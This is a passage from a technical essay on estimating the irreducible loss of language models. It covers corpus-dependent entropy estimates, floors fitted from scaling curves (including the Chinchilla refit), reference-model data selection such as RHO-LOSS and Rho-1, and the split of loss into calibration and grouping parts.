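Teahan and Cleary's compressor, which started each text untrained, needed 1.57 bits per character for the King James Bible, 1.62 for Malone's six volumes, 1.66 for Jane Austen's novels and 1.94 for the Brown Corpus. The Brown Corpus consists of 500 separate documents, so the program has to keep adjusting. The results differ by more than a third of a bit per character, even though the program, text format and method were the same.

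Mixing sources doesn't give English a single natural entropy either. A predictor reading a long document must first work out what kind of text it is, but this adds little to the entropy per character. Identifying one of a million equally likely authors takes about 20 bits, or 0.002 bits per character over 10,000 characters. After that, the entropy is essentially that of the particular author. The entropy of "English" is then the average over all the authors and genres in the collection, weighted by how much text each contributes, so it depends on which texts are selected. If one genre has an entropy of 0.5 bits per character and another 0.9, any figure between the two is correct for some mixture of them.

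How much a predictor should know in advance also depends on which kind of text the floor is for. Training on the rest of *Emma* and Austen's five other novels reduced the compressor's loss on the last chapter from 2.93 bits per character to 1.56. The floors for "English" and for "a chapter by Jane Austen" differ at the start of the chapter, when a reader who hasn't been told the author is still working out who it is.

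Shannon's figure of about one bit per character therefore can't serve as the irreducible loss for a model tested on web pages, and neither can a figure from novels or poems. The sample, alphabet and context length have to match those used to measure the model's loss. The entropy of Malone's biography may differ from that of recent web text by several tenths of a bit per character, and the best models' loss could exceed the irreducible loss by less than that.

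## Can the floor be read off a scaling curve?

Estimates of the entropy of English mostly come from texts other than the ones on which developers measure a model's loss. A scaling curve avoids that mismatch. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, measure every loss on the same held-out text, and extrapolate to unlimited size and data. The usual formula is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

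where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the last two terms shrink to zero and only the fitted floor $E$ remains. On the usual reading, $E$ estimates the irreducible loss and the two falling terms estimate the average KL divergence from the truth to the model. If that is right, the fit separates the two quantities that a single loss only gives as a sum.

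### Reading a constant as an entropy

Henighan and colleagues proposed this reading in 2020. They trained transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and computer-generated mathematics problems, and fitted the losses with a constant plus one power law, either in model size or in computation. Both curves should approach the same limit, so the two constants provide a check on each other. Some of their floors, in nats per token, were:

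| Data | Floor from model size | Floor from computation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.20 | 2.21 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The image floors agree closely, but one mathematics floor is double the other. Henighan and colleagues suspect the difference comes from weight decay, a training technique that tends to raise the loss early in training and lower it later.

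The smallest images gave the strongest result. Each has 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, making 192 tokens. The fitted formula puts a billion-parameter model 0.020 nats per token above the floor, or 3.8 nats for a whole image with an entropy of about 600 nats. Henighan and colleagues concluded that such models may be nearly perfect. But this excess depends on the second decimal place of the floor, and the two floors differ by 0.01 nats per token, half the estimated excess. For 32×32 images, the same calculation gives an excess of about 360 nats per image.

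A small excess loss can still matter. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify pictures, larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where the original loss had almost stopped falling.

Henighan and colleagues wrote that they could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. The losses of GPT-3 and its smaller versions followed a power law with no constant term, so the loss would approach zero if the trend continued.

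### What else the constant can contain

The reading requires that the formula stays correct far beyond the measured range, and that the models approach the true distribution as they grow. Henighan and colleagues state the second assumption openly: given unlimited data, and then unlimited size and computation, a transformer could model the data exactly. (With unlimited data first, the model cannot overfit, so the argument needs no extra measures against overfitting.) In general,

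$$E = \text{irreducible loss} + \text{error that never goes away} + \text{extrapolation error}.$$

The lasting error can only raise the constant, but the extrapolation error can raise or lower it. So a fitted floor is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the irreducible loss, whereas a held-out loss is at least an upper bound.

A floor fitted with short context windows can be much too high for a model given whole documents. Training usually averages the loss over every position in the window, including early positions with little text before them. Cagnetta and colleagues give the lowest possible value of this average as the mean of $H_1, H_2, \ldots, H_T$ for a window of $T$ tokens. If the gap between $H_n$ and the entropy rate shrinks as $n^{-0.27}$, the rate they found for Wikipedia articles, the average gap over a long window is about 1.4 times the gap at its last position.

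**A fixed amount of data.** If every model trains on the same number of tokens, $B/D^{\beta}$ is the same in every run and becomes part of the constant. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small byte-level models on educational web text, for which they assumed an irreducible loss of 0.411 nats per byte. When they varied only model size and trained on 8.5 billion bytes each time, the constant in their curve was 0.657. Their model with 170 million parameters had a loss of 0.764. Treating 0.657 as the entropy of the text would put that model's excess loss at 0.107 nats per byte, but its excess over the assumed floor of 0.411 is 0.353.

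**Limits of the recipe or architecture.** A model may have the same extra loss at every size because it was trained on one kind of text and tested on another, or because its architecture cannot represent some pattern. This extra loss adds to the curve's constant term.

**Error that shrinks very slowly.** In the cellular automaton experiments described earlier, the models' loss under rule 30 did not fall with more computation, although the irreducible loss was zero. In a scaling fit, all of that loss would have appeared as entropy. Error that does shrink, but slowly, is also hard to detect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared two formulas, one with a single power law in model size and the other with two, one of which shrinks slowly. When they predicted the losses of publicly released models at sizes left out of the fit, the formulas' typical errors differed by at most 0.001 nats per byte.

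There is also no settled reason to add the size and data terms together, as the usual formula does. Majumdar derives a law that adds only the larger of the two to the same conditional entropy. The two laws look alike when developers increase size and data in balance, because both terms shrink together, but they differ when one resource runs short. If the data is fixed, the loss under Majumdar's law falls as models grow, then stops falling once the data term becomes the larger one, whereas under the usual formula it flattens gradually. Fitting the wrong law can therefore give a wrong estimate of the floor.

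### The Chinchilla fit and its correction

The best-known estimate of the floor for language comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They fitted the formula to the final losses of more than 400 models and got $E = 1.6934$ nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of those runs from a published figure, reading each model's size and computation from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour, and refitted the formula to 240 of them.

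| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ and $\alpha$ | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| $B$ and $\beta$ | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Size term for Chinchilla | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term for Chinchilla | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's implied excess | 0.227 | 0.157 |

The refit cuts Chinchilla's implied excess loss by almost a third, and nearly all of the change is in the data term. The two fits also imply slightly different losses for Chinchilla, 1.921 nats per token in the original and 1.974 in the refit. The disagreement about excess loss is larger when both floors are subtracted from the same loss. A loss of 1.974 is 0.157 above the refitted floor but 0.281 above the original one.

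The original error was numerical. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the five numbers by minimising a penalty on the prediction errors, averaged over the runs instead of summed. Averaging does not move the minimum, but it makes every improvement hundreds of times smaller. Their optimizer was set to stop when improvements became very small, so it stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed this explanation.

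The same fault made their confidence intervals far too narrow. They estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data, but each repeat also stopped close to where it started. They reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

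Rounding added further error. The published paper gives $\beta$ as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise 0.2849 in comments in its source files. With the rounded values, Chinchilla's implied excess is 0.247 instead of 0.227.

Two findings favor the refit over the original fit. It matches the recovered losses better, and it implies that compute-optimal training at Chinchilla's scale uses about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original fit implied about 70. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at about 20, and two other methods in their paper give similar ratios. But this agreement mainly supports the refitted exponents, because the floor could be wrong by several hundredths of a nat without changing the implied ratio much.

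The refit uses losses read from the colours in the figure, which are accurate only to within about 0.01. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very little data for their size, where the formula fits badly. The standard error of the new floor is 0.03, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.76 to 1.88. If Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, its excess could be from 0.10 to 0.22 nats per token. That interval reflects only the uncertainty from which runs were sampled, and it assumes that the formula is correct.

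### Why small errors move the floor so far

Over a limited range of sizes, a lower floor with a smaller exponent fits almost as well as a higher floor with a larger one. Three models are enough to show why. Suppose that their sizes increase by equal factors and that the excess follows one power law. The excess then shrinks by the same factor at each step, so

$$(L_2 - E)^2 = (L_1 - E)(L_3 - E), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E = \frac{L_1 L_3 - L_2^2}{L_1 + L_3 - 2L_2}.$$

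The denominator is the first fall in loss minus the second. The estimate of the floor therefore depends on how much the curve bends, and the bend is usually small compared with the losses.

DataDecide is a family of openly released models. Three of them, trained on C4, have 28.8 million, 190.5 million and 1.28 billion parameters, so the size grows by a factor of about 6.7 at each step. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured their average losses on the August 2026 web text as 0.7823, 0.6167 and 0.5098 nats per byte. The loss falls by 0.166 and then by 0.107, and the estimate of the floor depends on the difference between these two drops, which is 0.059. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the middle loss is wrong by 0.005, which is less than 1%.

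| Middle loss | Floor | Exponent | Excess of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6217 | 0.253 | 0.19 | 0.256 |
| 0.6167 (measured) | 0.316 | 0.23 | 0.194 |
| 0.6117 | 0.359 | 0.27 | 0.151 |

An error of 0.005 could realistically come from the random seed, a learning rate that suits one model size better than another, or a slightly wrong formula. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a single power law to the losses of a much larger set of public models and still had typical errors of 0.002 to 0.006 nats per byte.

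Extra runs help less in estimating the floor if they all cover the same range. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the losses of their byte-level models at 78 combinations of size and training data. With the floor set at 0.593 bits per byte, the typical error was 0.0193. When they fitted the floor too, the error on the same runs fell to 0.0191, but the error on sizes left out of the fit rose from 0.0290 to 0.0304. Fitting the floor barely reduced the first error and increased the second, so these runs contain little information about the floor.

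### A thin fit

An entropy estimate for gene activity shows what can go wrong with fewer runs. Kendiukhov (2026, *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*) trained models to fill in hidden measurements of how active each of 512 genes is in a cell, using 18 runs, three at each of six sizes from 533 to 100 million parameters. Fitting a constant plus a power law to the mean squared error gave a floor of 1.444, which Kendiukhov converted to about 2.3 bits of irreducible uncertainty per hidden measurement.

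The fit explains about 86% of the variation, but most of that variation comes from the smallest model. The fitted curve predicts an error of 1.85 for that model, but the measured average was 2.10. This miss of 0.25 is larger than the range across the other five sizes, 1.462 to 1.600. The largest model also did slightly worse than the next largest. All sizes trained for the same number of steps, so the curve may have flattened because the largest model needed more training or a different learning rate.

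The search procedure may even have set the floor, because Kendiukhov tried floors only up to 99% of the lowest error in any run. The best size had an average error of 1.462 and a standard deviation of 0.003, so the lowest single error was probably about 1.459. Taking 99% of that gives 1.444, which matches the reported floor. If the search limit did set the floor, a wider search would have produced a higher one.

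Another problem is that the conversion to bits treats the errors as Gaussian with the same variance for every gene, but the errors for some genes were ten times as large as for others. For a given average variance, both assumptions can only raise the calculated entropy. If the genes' variances follow a lognormal distribution with the reported spread, assuming equal variances alone adds about 0.15 bits. Kendiukhov calls the conversion heuristic and the result preliminary.

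### A fitted range for recent web text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to estimate the floor more precisely by fitting several model families at once. They used 28 settings, each a set of two to ten similar models, from five families: Pythia, two versions of DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi. Every loss was measured on the August 2026 web text, so they required all five families to have the same floor. They modeled the rest of each family's loss as its own power law plus a slowly shrinking term, which they had measured separately using the disagreement between similar models.

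They then tried a series of candidate floors. For each one, they refitted the ten family-specific numbers and recorded the remaining squared error. This procedure, called profiling, shows how much the fit worsens as the floor moves away from its best value, which was 0.317 nats per byte. They kept every floor whose squared error was at most 26% above the minimum, which gave a range from 0.260 to 0.352. A 26% larger squared error means a typical error only 12% larger, so a floor of 0.260 fits the 28 losses almost as well as 0.317. Finally, they lowered the top of the range to 0.334, the lowest loss any model had achieved on the text.

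The 26% cut-off comes from a standard test that would give a 95% confidence interval under ideal conditions, including independent, roughly Gaussian errors with equal variance after weighting. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the result a "sensitivity range" because these conditions do not hold. Their weights reflect how evenly the models cover the range of sizes, not how precise each loss is. The range is also calculated as if the slowly shrinking term were known exactly.

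It also leaves out other errors. Every model was tested on the same 96 segments, so an unusually hard sample would raise all the losses, and probably the floor, without widening the range. A wrong formula could also move the whole range. The formula has no data term, although the families differ in how they use data. All the Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a text collection from 2020. An infinitely large Pythia model trained on the same tokens would still have no web pages from 2026 in its training data, so there is little reason to expect its loss to approach the entropy of such pages, as the shared floor requires.

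On C4, the same method gave a floor of 0.385 nats per byte, with a range from 0.320 to 0.425. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use an earlier C4 floor of 0.437 in some comparisons. GLM-4.5-Base and DeepSeek-V3-Base both have losses below that earlier floor, at 0.417 and 0.430, so either it was too high or both models had memorised some of the test passages.

### Comparisons and forecasts that survive

Scaling curves can still be useful when the floor is uncertain. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs for models that read both images and text. One design passes images through a separately trained network, the visual encoder, before the language model receives them, and the other feeds pixels directly to the language model. The researchers fitted the lowest loss at each computing budget with a constant plus a power law, and used the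 same constant for both designs because they predict the same data.

Chen and colleagues' budgets for the image tasks covered only a factor of ten, with six points for each design. They say that a shared floor is an assumption and that their data do not identify it. They therefore varied the floor from 0.05 to 1.45 times its fitted value and refitted everything else each time. With almost no floor, the exponent for the encoder design on image tasks dropped from 0.300 to 0.144. But at every floor they tried, loss fell faster for the design without an encoder.

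Moving the floor by 10% in either direction raised the squared error by at most 27%. With only twelve points and five free parameters, the test that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used would accept an increase of up to 80%, so floors more than 10% away would pass too. Within the 10% band, the difference between the two exponents hardly changed. The computation at which the design without an encoder should catch up varied more, from $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ to $9.0 \times 10^{21}$ operations. This forecast also assumes that both designs have the same floor. If the design without an encoder had a higher one, it might never catch up.

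Short-range forecasts were also accurate. Chen and colleagues fitted the curves to their four smallest budgets and predicted the loss at a budget 2.5 times larger for image tasks and five times larger for text. All four predictions were off by about 2% or less.

The Delphi models, from the open research project Marin, passed a much harder test in 2026. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers registered a forecast of the final loss for their largest run, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, before the result was known. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less computation, and it was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

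Success at that distance is evidence about the bend in the curve. If parameters grow with the square root of computation, 300 times as much computation means about 17 times as many parameters. At that size, the three DataDecide curves in the table above give losses of 0.402, 0.416 and 0.428 nats per byte. A single measurement accurate to 0.2% would easily decide between them and greatly narrow the range of possible floors.

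An accurate forecast of a large run's loss from smaller runs would support the fitted floor only as the floor of that training recipe. Suppose that a limited context or an unsuitable mixture of training text adds 0.03 nats per byte to the loss at every size. The small runs and the large run both include this penalty, so the forecast can be accurate even though the fitted floor is 0.03 nats per byte above the irreducible loss. An accurate forecast also cannot rule out that part of the loss starts to fall only at scales beyond the largest run.

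Changing the training recipe can reveal avoidable error in the limit of a scaling curve. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues on training with unlimited computation but limited data. When training reused the same data many times with carefully tuned regularization, ensembles of several models could outperform larger single models. If that advantage remains however large the single models become, the limit of the single-model curve includes error that the same data could have removed. In the fits by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues at 8.5 billion bytes of training data, the constant was only slightly lower for ensembles of three models (0.655 nats per byte) than for single models (0.657).

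### Predicting the exponent from the text

The floor and the exponent are hard to separate because both are estimated from the same few losses. An independent estimate of the exponent would help, and Cagnetta and colleagues have a theory that predicts it from the statistics of the text for models limited by the amount of training data.

Their argument starts with correlations between tokens $n$ positions apart, which weaken in proportion to $n^{-\kappa}$. In a sample of $P$ tokens, random noise in such a correlation is about $1/\sqrt{P}$. A model can learn to use a token $n$ positions back only if the correlation at that distance is stronger than the noise. The usable distance therefore grows as $P^{1/(2\kappa)}$. If the model predicts well from everything within that distance, most of its remaining excess is the information in more distant text. This information decreases as $n^{-\gamma}$,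 so

$$L(P) - H_\infty \;\propto\; P^{-\gamma/(2\kappa)}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents and found that the prediction closely matched the losses of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories and Wikipedia articles. The match depends on how quickly models learn to use nearby text. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the theory to fail for shallow networks and simple word-counting models, because these learn to use nearby text more slowly.

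Knowing the exponent could narrow the range for the floor in the DataDecide example. Suppose theory gave the exponent's value, 0.23, to within 6%, the relative uncertainty of $\gamma$ for the Wikipedia articles. If the losses of the smallest and largest models were exact, the floor would lie between 0.297 and 0.332 nats per byte. With the exponent unknown, an error of 0.005 in the middle loss could move the estimate anywhere from 0.253 to 0.359.

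The theory cannot yet be used this way. It covers only the effect of more data, but DataDecide's larger models have more parameters as well as more data. Its value of $\gamma$ also comes from model losses, which only bound the entropies from above. More importantly, the theory predicts how fast the loss approaches the entropy rate $H_\infty$, but not the value of $H_\infty$. To show that the curves for different context lengths have the same shape, Cagnetta and colleagues divide each loss by $n^{-\gamma}$. This works only if the entropy rate is negligible compared with the losses at those lengths, so their test in effect sets the floor to zero.

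## Can a second model show which examples are still learnable?

A scaling curve gives at most one floor for a whole dataset. A developer choosing which examples to train on needs an estimate for each example, because a high loss could mean that the model has more to learn or that nobody could have predicted the outcome. One way to tell these apart is to train a second model, the reference, on separate data. If the reference also has a high loss on the example, the method treats that loss as irreducible. If the reference has a low loss, the current model can presumably learn to do as well. The example's score is the current model's loss on it minus the reference's loss.

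### Deriving the score from held-out loss

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) derives this score from the goal of choosing the examples that would most reduce the loss on a held-out set. At each training step, the method draws a large batch of candidates and trains on only a tenth of them. Finding the best candidates by training on every one would take far too much compute.

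Let $D$ be the data that the model has already learned from, $H$ the held-out set and $(x, y)$ a candidate. Write $L(y \mid x; D)$ for the loss on $y$ after learning from $D$. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, the order in which data arrive makes no difference, so the joint probability of $y$ and the held-out outcomes factors in two ways:

$$p(y \mid x; D)\; p(H \mid D, (x,y)) = p(H \mid D)\; p(y \mid x; D, H).$$

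This assumes that an input without its label does not change any prediction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{\ln p(H \mid D, (x,y)) - \ln p(H \mid D)}_{\text{reduction in held-out loss}} = L(y \mid x; D) - L(y \mid x; D, H).$$

The candidate helps to predict the held-out set exactly as much as the held-out set helps to predict the candidate. Computing the right side requires no trial training on candidates, but it requires a model that has learned from both $D$ and $H$.

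Mindermann and colleagues made three approximations to make this practical, and called the resulting method RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection). First, they replaced Bayesian updating with ordinary gradient descent. Second, they trained the reference model on $H$ alone, so its losses can be computed once, before the main model's training starts. Third, the reference model can be much smaller than the main model. The method also selects the highest-scoring candidates together, as if training on one did not change the scores of the others.

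They checked the approximations on handwritten digits, with duplicated images and 10% of labels changed at random. They compared each approximation with a group of five networks that were retrained after every step until they stopped improving. The rank correlation with this group was 0.76 for a single network taking one gradient step per batch. It fell to 0.63 when the reference stopped learning from new training data, and to 0.51 when the reference had a quarter as many parameters. Part of the disagreement arises because each version trains on different examples, which makes the networks themselves increasingly different.

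### Four examples

Suppose a model is learning to classify photographs of clothing. The table shows the probability that the model and the reference each give to the recorded label, and the resulting losses in nats.

| Example | Model's probability | Reference's probability | Model's loss | Reference's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt mislabelled as a dress | 0.02 | 0.025 | 3.91 | 3.69 | 0.22 |
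| Ordinary shirt, already learned | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Jacket, not yet learned | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.11 | 1.50 |
| Rare garment, correctly labelled | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 3.00 | −1.39 |

The mislabelled shirt has the highest loss, so a method that selected the hardest examples would choose it first. But its score is low because the reference model can't predict the wrong label either. The jacket correctly gets the highest score.

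The rare garment gets the lowest score because the reference model predicts its label poorly. If the best possible predictor would give the correct label a probability of 0.90, the model has as much to learn from this garment as from the jacket. But the score treats all 3.00 nats of the reference model's loss as irreducible, although 2.89 of them come from the reference model's own error.

The last score is also negative, and true excess loss cannot be negative on average. But even a perfect reference produces some negative scores. If a coin lands on one with probability 0.7 and the model predicts 0.8, the model has a lower loss than the perfect reference whenever a one occurs.

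On fresh examples from one source, subtracting the reference's loss from the model's cancels the irreducible loss. The average score therefore understates the model's average excess loss by the reference's average excess loss. This does not hold for examples the model has trained on.

When choosing training data, it can be reasonable to give rare examples a low score. Mindermann and colleagues point out that learning an unusual example does little to reduce the average held-out loss, because few held-out examples resemble it. They tested this on a version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset in which a fifth of the classes supplied 80% of the images. RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did. They also warn that this kind of selection might harm performance on data about minority groups.

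### Does it speed up training?

Mindermann and colleagues compared RHO-LOSS with random selection on seven datasets. The table gives the number of epochs (normally passes through the data) each method took to reach a target accuracy. CINIC-10 is another image dataset, and SST-2 tests whether a model can recognise the sentiment of a sentence.

| Dataset | Target accuracy | Epochs, random | Epochs, RHO-LOSS | Final accuracy, random and RHO-LOSS |
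|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 69% | 30 | 2 | 70% and 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.5% | 133 | 77 | 54% and 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels changed | 47.5% | 116 | 65 | 50% and 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 77.5% | 97 | 38 | 80% and 83% |
| SST-2 | 90% | 6 | 3 | 90% and 92% |

Clothing-1M contains more than a million photographs with labels taken from the web, many of them wrong. On this dataset, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection to reach the same performance, on average across several network designs. Each step takes more computation, because the model scores ten candidates for every one it trains on. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that this scoring takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training itself. On one network, RHO-LOSS reduced total computation by a factor of 2.7, including the computation used to train the reference model.

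Both parts of the score mattered. On Clothing-1M, selecting examples by the model's loss alone gave only 65% accuracy, and selecting them by low reference loss alone gave 48%.

The reference model for Clothing-1M was 62% accurate, ten points below the best model trained with its help. Its loss was therefore almost certainly far above the irreducible loss, yet it still identified useful examples. In other tests, a small reference model with 21 times fewer parameters than the main network sped up training at least as much as a large one did. For the smaller datasets, Mindermann and colleagues reserved part of the training data for the reference model and withheld it from every method, which puts random selection at a disadvantage. They found similar speedups without reserved data when they trained two reference models on different halves of the training set and used each to score the other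 half.

The gains did not carry over to ordinary text. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, for the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on a standard machine, including the time spent scoring candidates. On three text collections, RHO-LOSS never achieved a lower validation loss than ordinary training. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, RHO-LOSS scored 75.7 against ordinary training's 77.1 after 6 hours, and 77.8 against 78.3 after 24.

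Kaddour and colleagues attribute many reported speedups to unfair comparisons. Models usually improve sharply near the end of training, when the developer lowers the learning rate, so a baseline measured partway through looks worse than one scheduled to finish at that point. Even when they ignored the compute used to score examples, ordinary training did as well as the selection methods. Their result is compatible with the one for Clothing-1M, where wrong labels give a selection method much more to remove.

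### Scoring individual tokens

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same subtraction to each token of a text. The model reads the whole text, but only the highest-scoring 60% or 70% of tokens contribute to the training loss. They call the score "excess loss", but it measures the excess over the reference model's loss, not over the irreducible loss.

They also trained the reference model on half a billion tokens of curated and machine-written mathematics, rather than on a random held-out sample of the training text. A low reference loss then partly indicates that a token resembles this material. A line of poetry could have a high reference loss because it is unlike mathematics, even if a reader of poetry would find it predictable.

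Selection produced large gains when Lin and colleagues continued training two models on mathematical web pages. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, averaged 38.1% on nine tests with selection and 21.6% without. Mistral-7B averaged 66.2% with selection and 55.8% without. But selection passed on some of what the reference model had learned from the curated data, and the baselines did not benefit from that data.

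Another of their experiments suggests how much the curated data mattered. They trained the reference on the same web pages as the main model and selected tokens by the reference's loss and by the entropy of its predictions. The best version raised TinyLlama's average on six tests by 3.3 points, compared with about 22.6 points when the reference was trained on curated data. The two experiments also used different scoring rules, so the curated data may not account for the whole difference.

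Lin and colleagues also tracked about 320,000 validation tokens during ordinary training. The loss fell substantially on 26% of them, stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. They suggest that the persistently high losses are likely due to aleatoric uncertainty, which even the best predictor can't remove. But one small model's failure to improve on these tokens is weak evidence for that.

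*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) tested Rho-1 by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch. The model averaged 38.53% accuracy on nine tests, compared with 38.52% for ordinary training with about the same computation. The errors reported for each test imply a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points on each average, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit. The paper's own method, which needs no reference model, scored 39.0% or 39.4%, depending on the version. It took 9.9 to 11.7 hours to reach a target loss that ordinary training reached in 5.3 hours, and the paper reports that Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as the paper's method.

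The evidence is more favourable for fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a trained model to a particular task. *ssToken* (2025) reports that reference-based selection gives substantial gains over training on all the data, but calls for more practical methods. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) uses Rho-1's score as a baseline for instruction tuning and matches the number of tokens that each method keeps as closely as possible. Overall, the benefit seems to depend on having noisy data or a reference with relevant extra knowledge, and there is little evidence that selection improves general pretraining from scratch.

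### Comparing whole predictions

The score depends on which outcome occurred. If the reference gives probabilities $r$ and the model gives $q$, the score for outcome $y$ is $\ln\,(r(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x))$. A developer can instead average the score over all possible outcomes, weighted by the reference's probabilities, which gives the KL divergence from the reference to the model. The divergence is less noisy than the score, and the developer can calculate it before the outcome is known. But it equals the model's excess loss only if the reference is right, and it doesn't use the observed outcomes to check that.

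Suppose the reference gives "one" a probability of 0.7 and the model gives it 0.5. The table shows the results, in nats, for three different true probabilities.

| True probability of "one" | Model's excess loss | Average score | KL from reference to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.087 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.252 | 0.082 |

In the first row, the model is perfect and the reference is wrong. The negative average score shows that the reference is the worse predictor, but the KL divergence is still 0.082. In the last row, both measures understate the excess, the KL divergence by more.

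Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used the KL divergence to estimate excess loss in individual contexts, then tested other signs of a model's ignorance against those estimates. For public models, they used 1,280 positions from 40 passages of the August 2026 web text. At each position, they averaged the divergence from a fixed reference to two or three models of similar size. They state that this average is the models' excess loss "if outcomes follow the reference".

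Both models in the calculation must use the same set of possible tokens, so the best available model can't always serve as the reference. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a different reference model for each family: MPT-30B for Pythia, OLMo-7B for DataDecide, Qwen2.5-72B for the smaller Qwen models and the 25-billion-parameter Delphi for the smaller Delphi models. They note that the size of the estimates depends on this choice.

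The references were some way from optimal. On the August text, Qwen2.5-72B had a loss of 0.395 nats per byte, 0.061 above DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's. Apart from sampling error and any memorised text, at least 0.061 of Qwen2.5-72B's loss is therefore excess. A reference from the same family as the smaller models may also share their mistakes, and where two models make the same prediction, the divergence is zero however wrong they are. Probes that predict a larger model's confidence have the same weakness, because they also use the larger model's predictions as the ground truth.

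### A ranking without a floor

Ranking examples requires a much less accurate reference than estimating the irreducible loss does. If the reference's loss were 0.5 nats too high on every example, the ranking would not change, but the estimate of the irreducible loss would be 0.5 nats too high. The reference's errors can distort the ranking only when they differ between examples, as with the rare garment.

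*Model Steering* (2025) gives a theoretical result that fits this pattern. It analyses training on the difference between a model's loss and a reference's loss, and bounds the expected loss of the trained model. The main penalty in the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the difference in losses}}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. Adding a constant to all the reference's losses does not change this variance. What keeps the penalty small is a reference whose losses rise and fall with those of a good model, even if they are much higher on average.

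A reference's average loss, like any held-out loss, is only an upper bound on the irreducible loss, and the strongest available model has no better reference to compare with. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with the DataDecide models, and left out the largest size because the quality of the reference becomes less certain as the models approach it.

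## How much excess loss can a perfectly calibrated predictor hide?

Even without a better reference, a developer can check a model's calibration using only its predictions and the outcomes. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases where it gives a particular prediction, the outcomes occur with the predicted frequencies. Miscalibration always adds to the loss, and a simple correction often removes most of that added loss. But calibration checks don't detect excess loss from other sources, which can be as large as the predictor's entire loss.

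### Two parts of the excess

Let $S$ be the prediction that a predictor gives in context $X$. Take all the cases with the same prediction $s$ and let $c_s$ be the frequencies with which the outcomes occur among them. For these cases, the predictor acts like someone who always says $s$ about a source with probabilities $c_s$. By the loss identity, its expected loss there is the entropy of $c_s$ plus the KL divergence from $c_s$ to $s$. Averaging over all predictions gives

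$$L(q) = H(Y \mid S) + \text{average } \mathrm{KL}(c_S \,\|\, S).$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees only the prediction. It is at least as large as $H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty for someone who sees the whole context, because the prediction is computed from the context. The difference is the conditional mutual information $I(Y; X \mid S)$, so

$$L(q) = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{irreducible loss}} + \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid S)}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\text{average } \mathrm{KL}(c_S \,\|\, S)}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

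The grouping loss is the information about the outcome that is in the context but not in the prediction. It arises when a predictor gives the same prediction for cases whose true probabilities differ.

Suppose a binary outcome equals 1 with probability 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.5 in the other half, and a predictor always predicts 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, because the outcome is 1 in 70% of cases. Its expected log loss is 0.611 nats, but the irreducible loss is the average of 0.325 and 0.693, or 0.509 nats. The difference of 0.102 nats is grouping loss.

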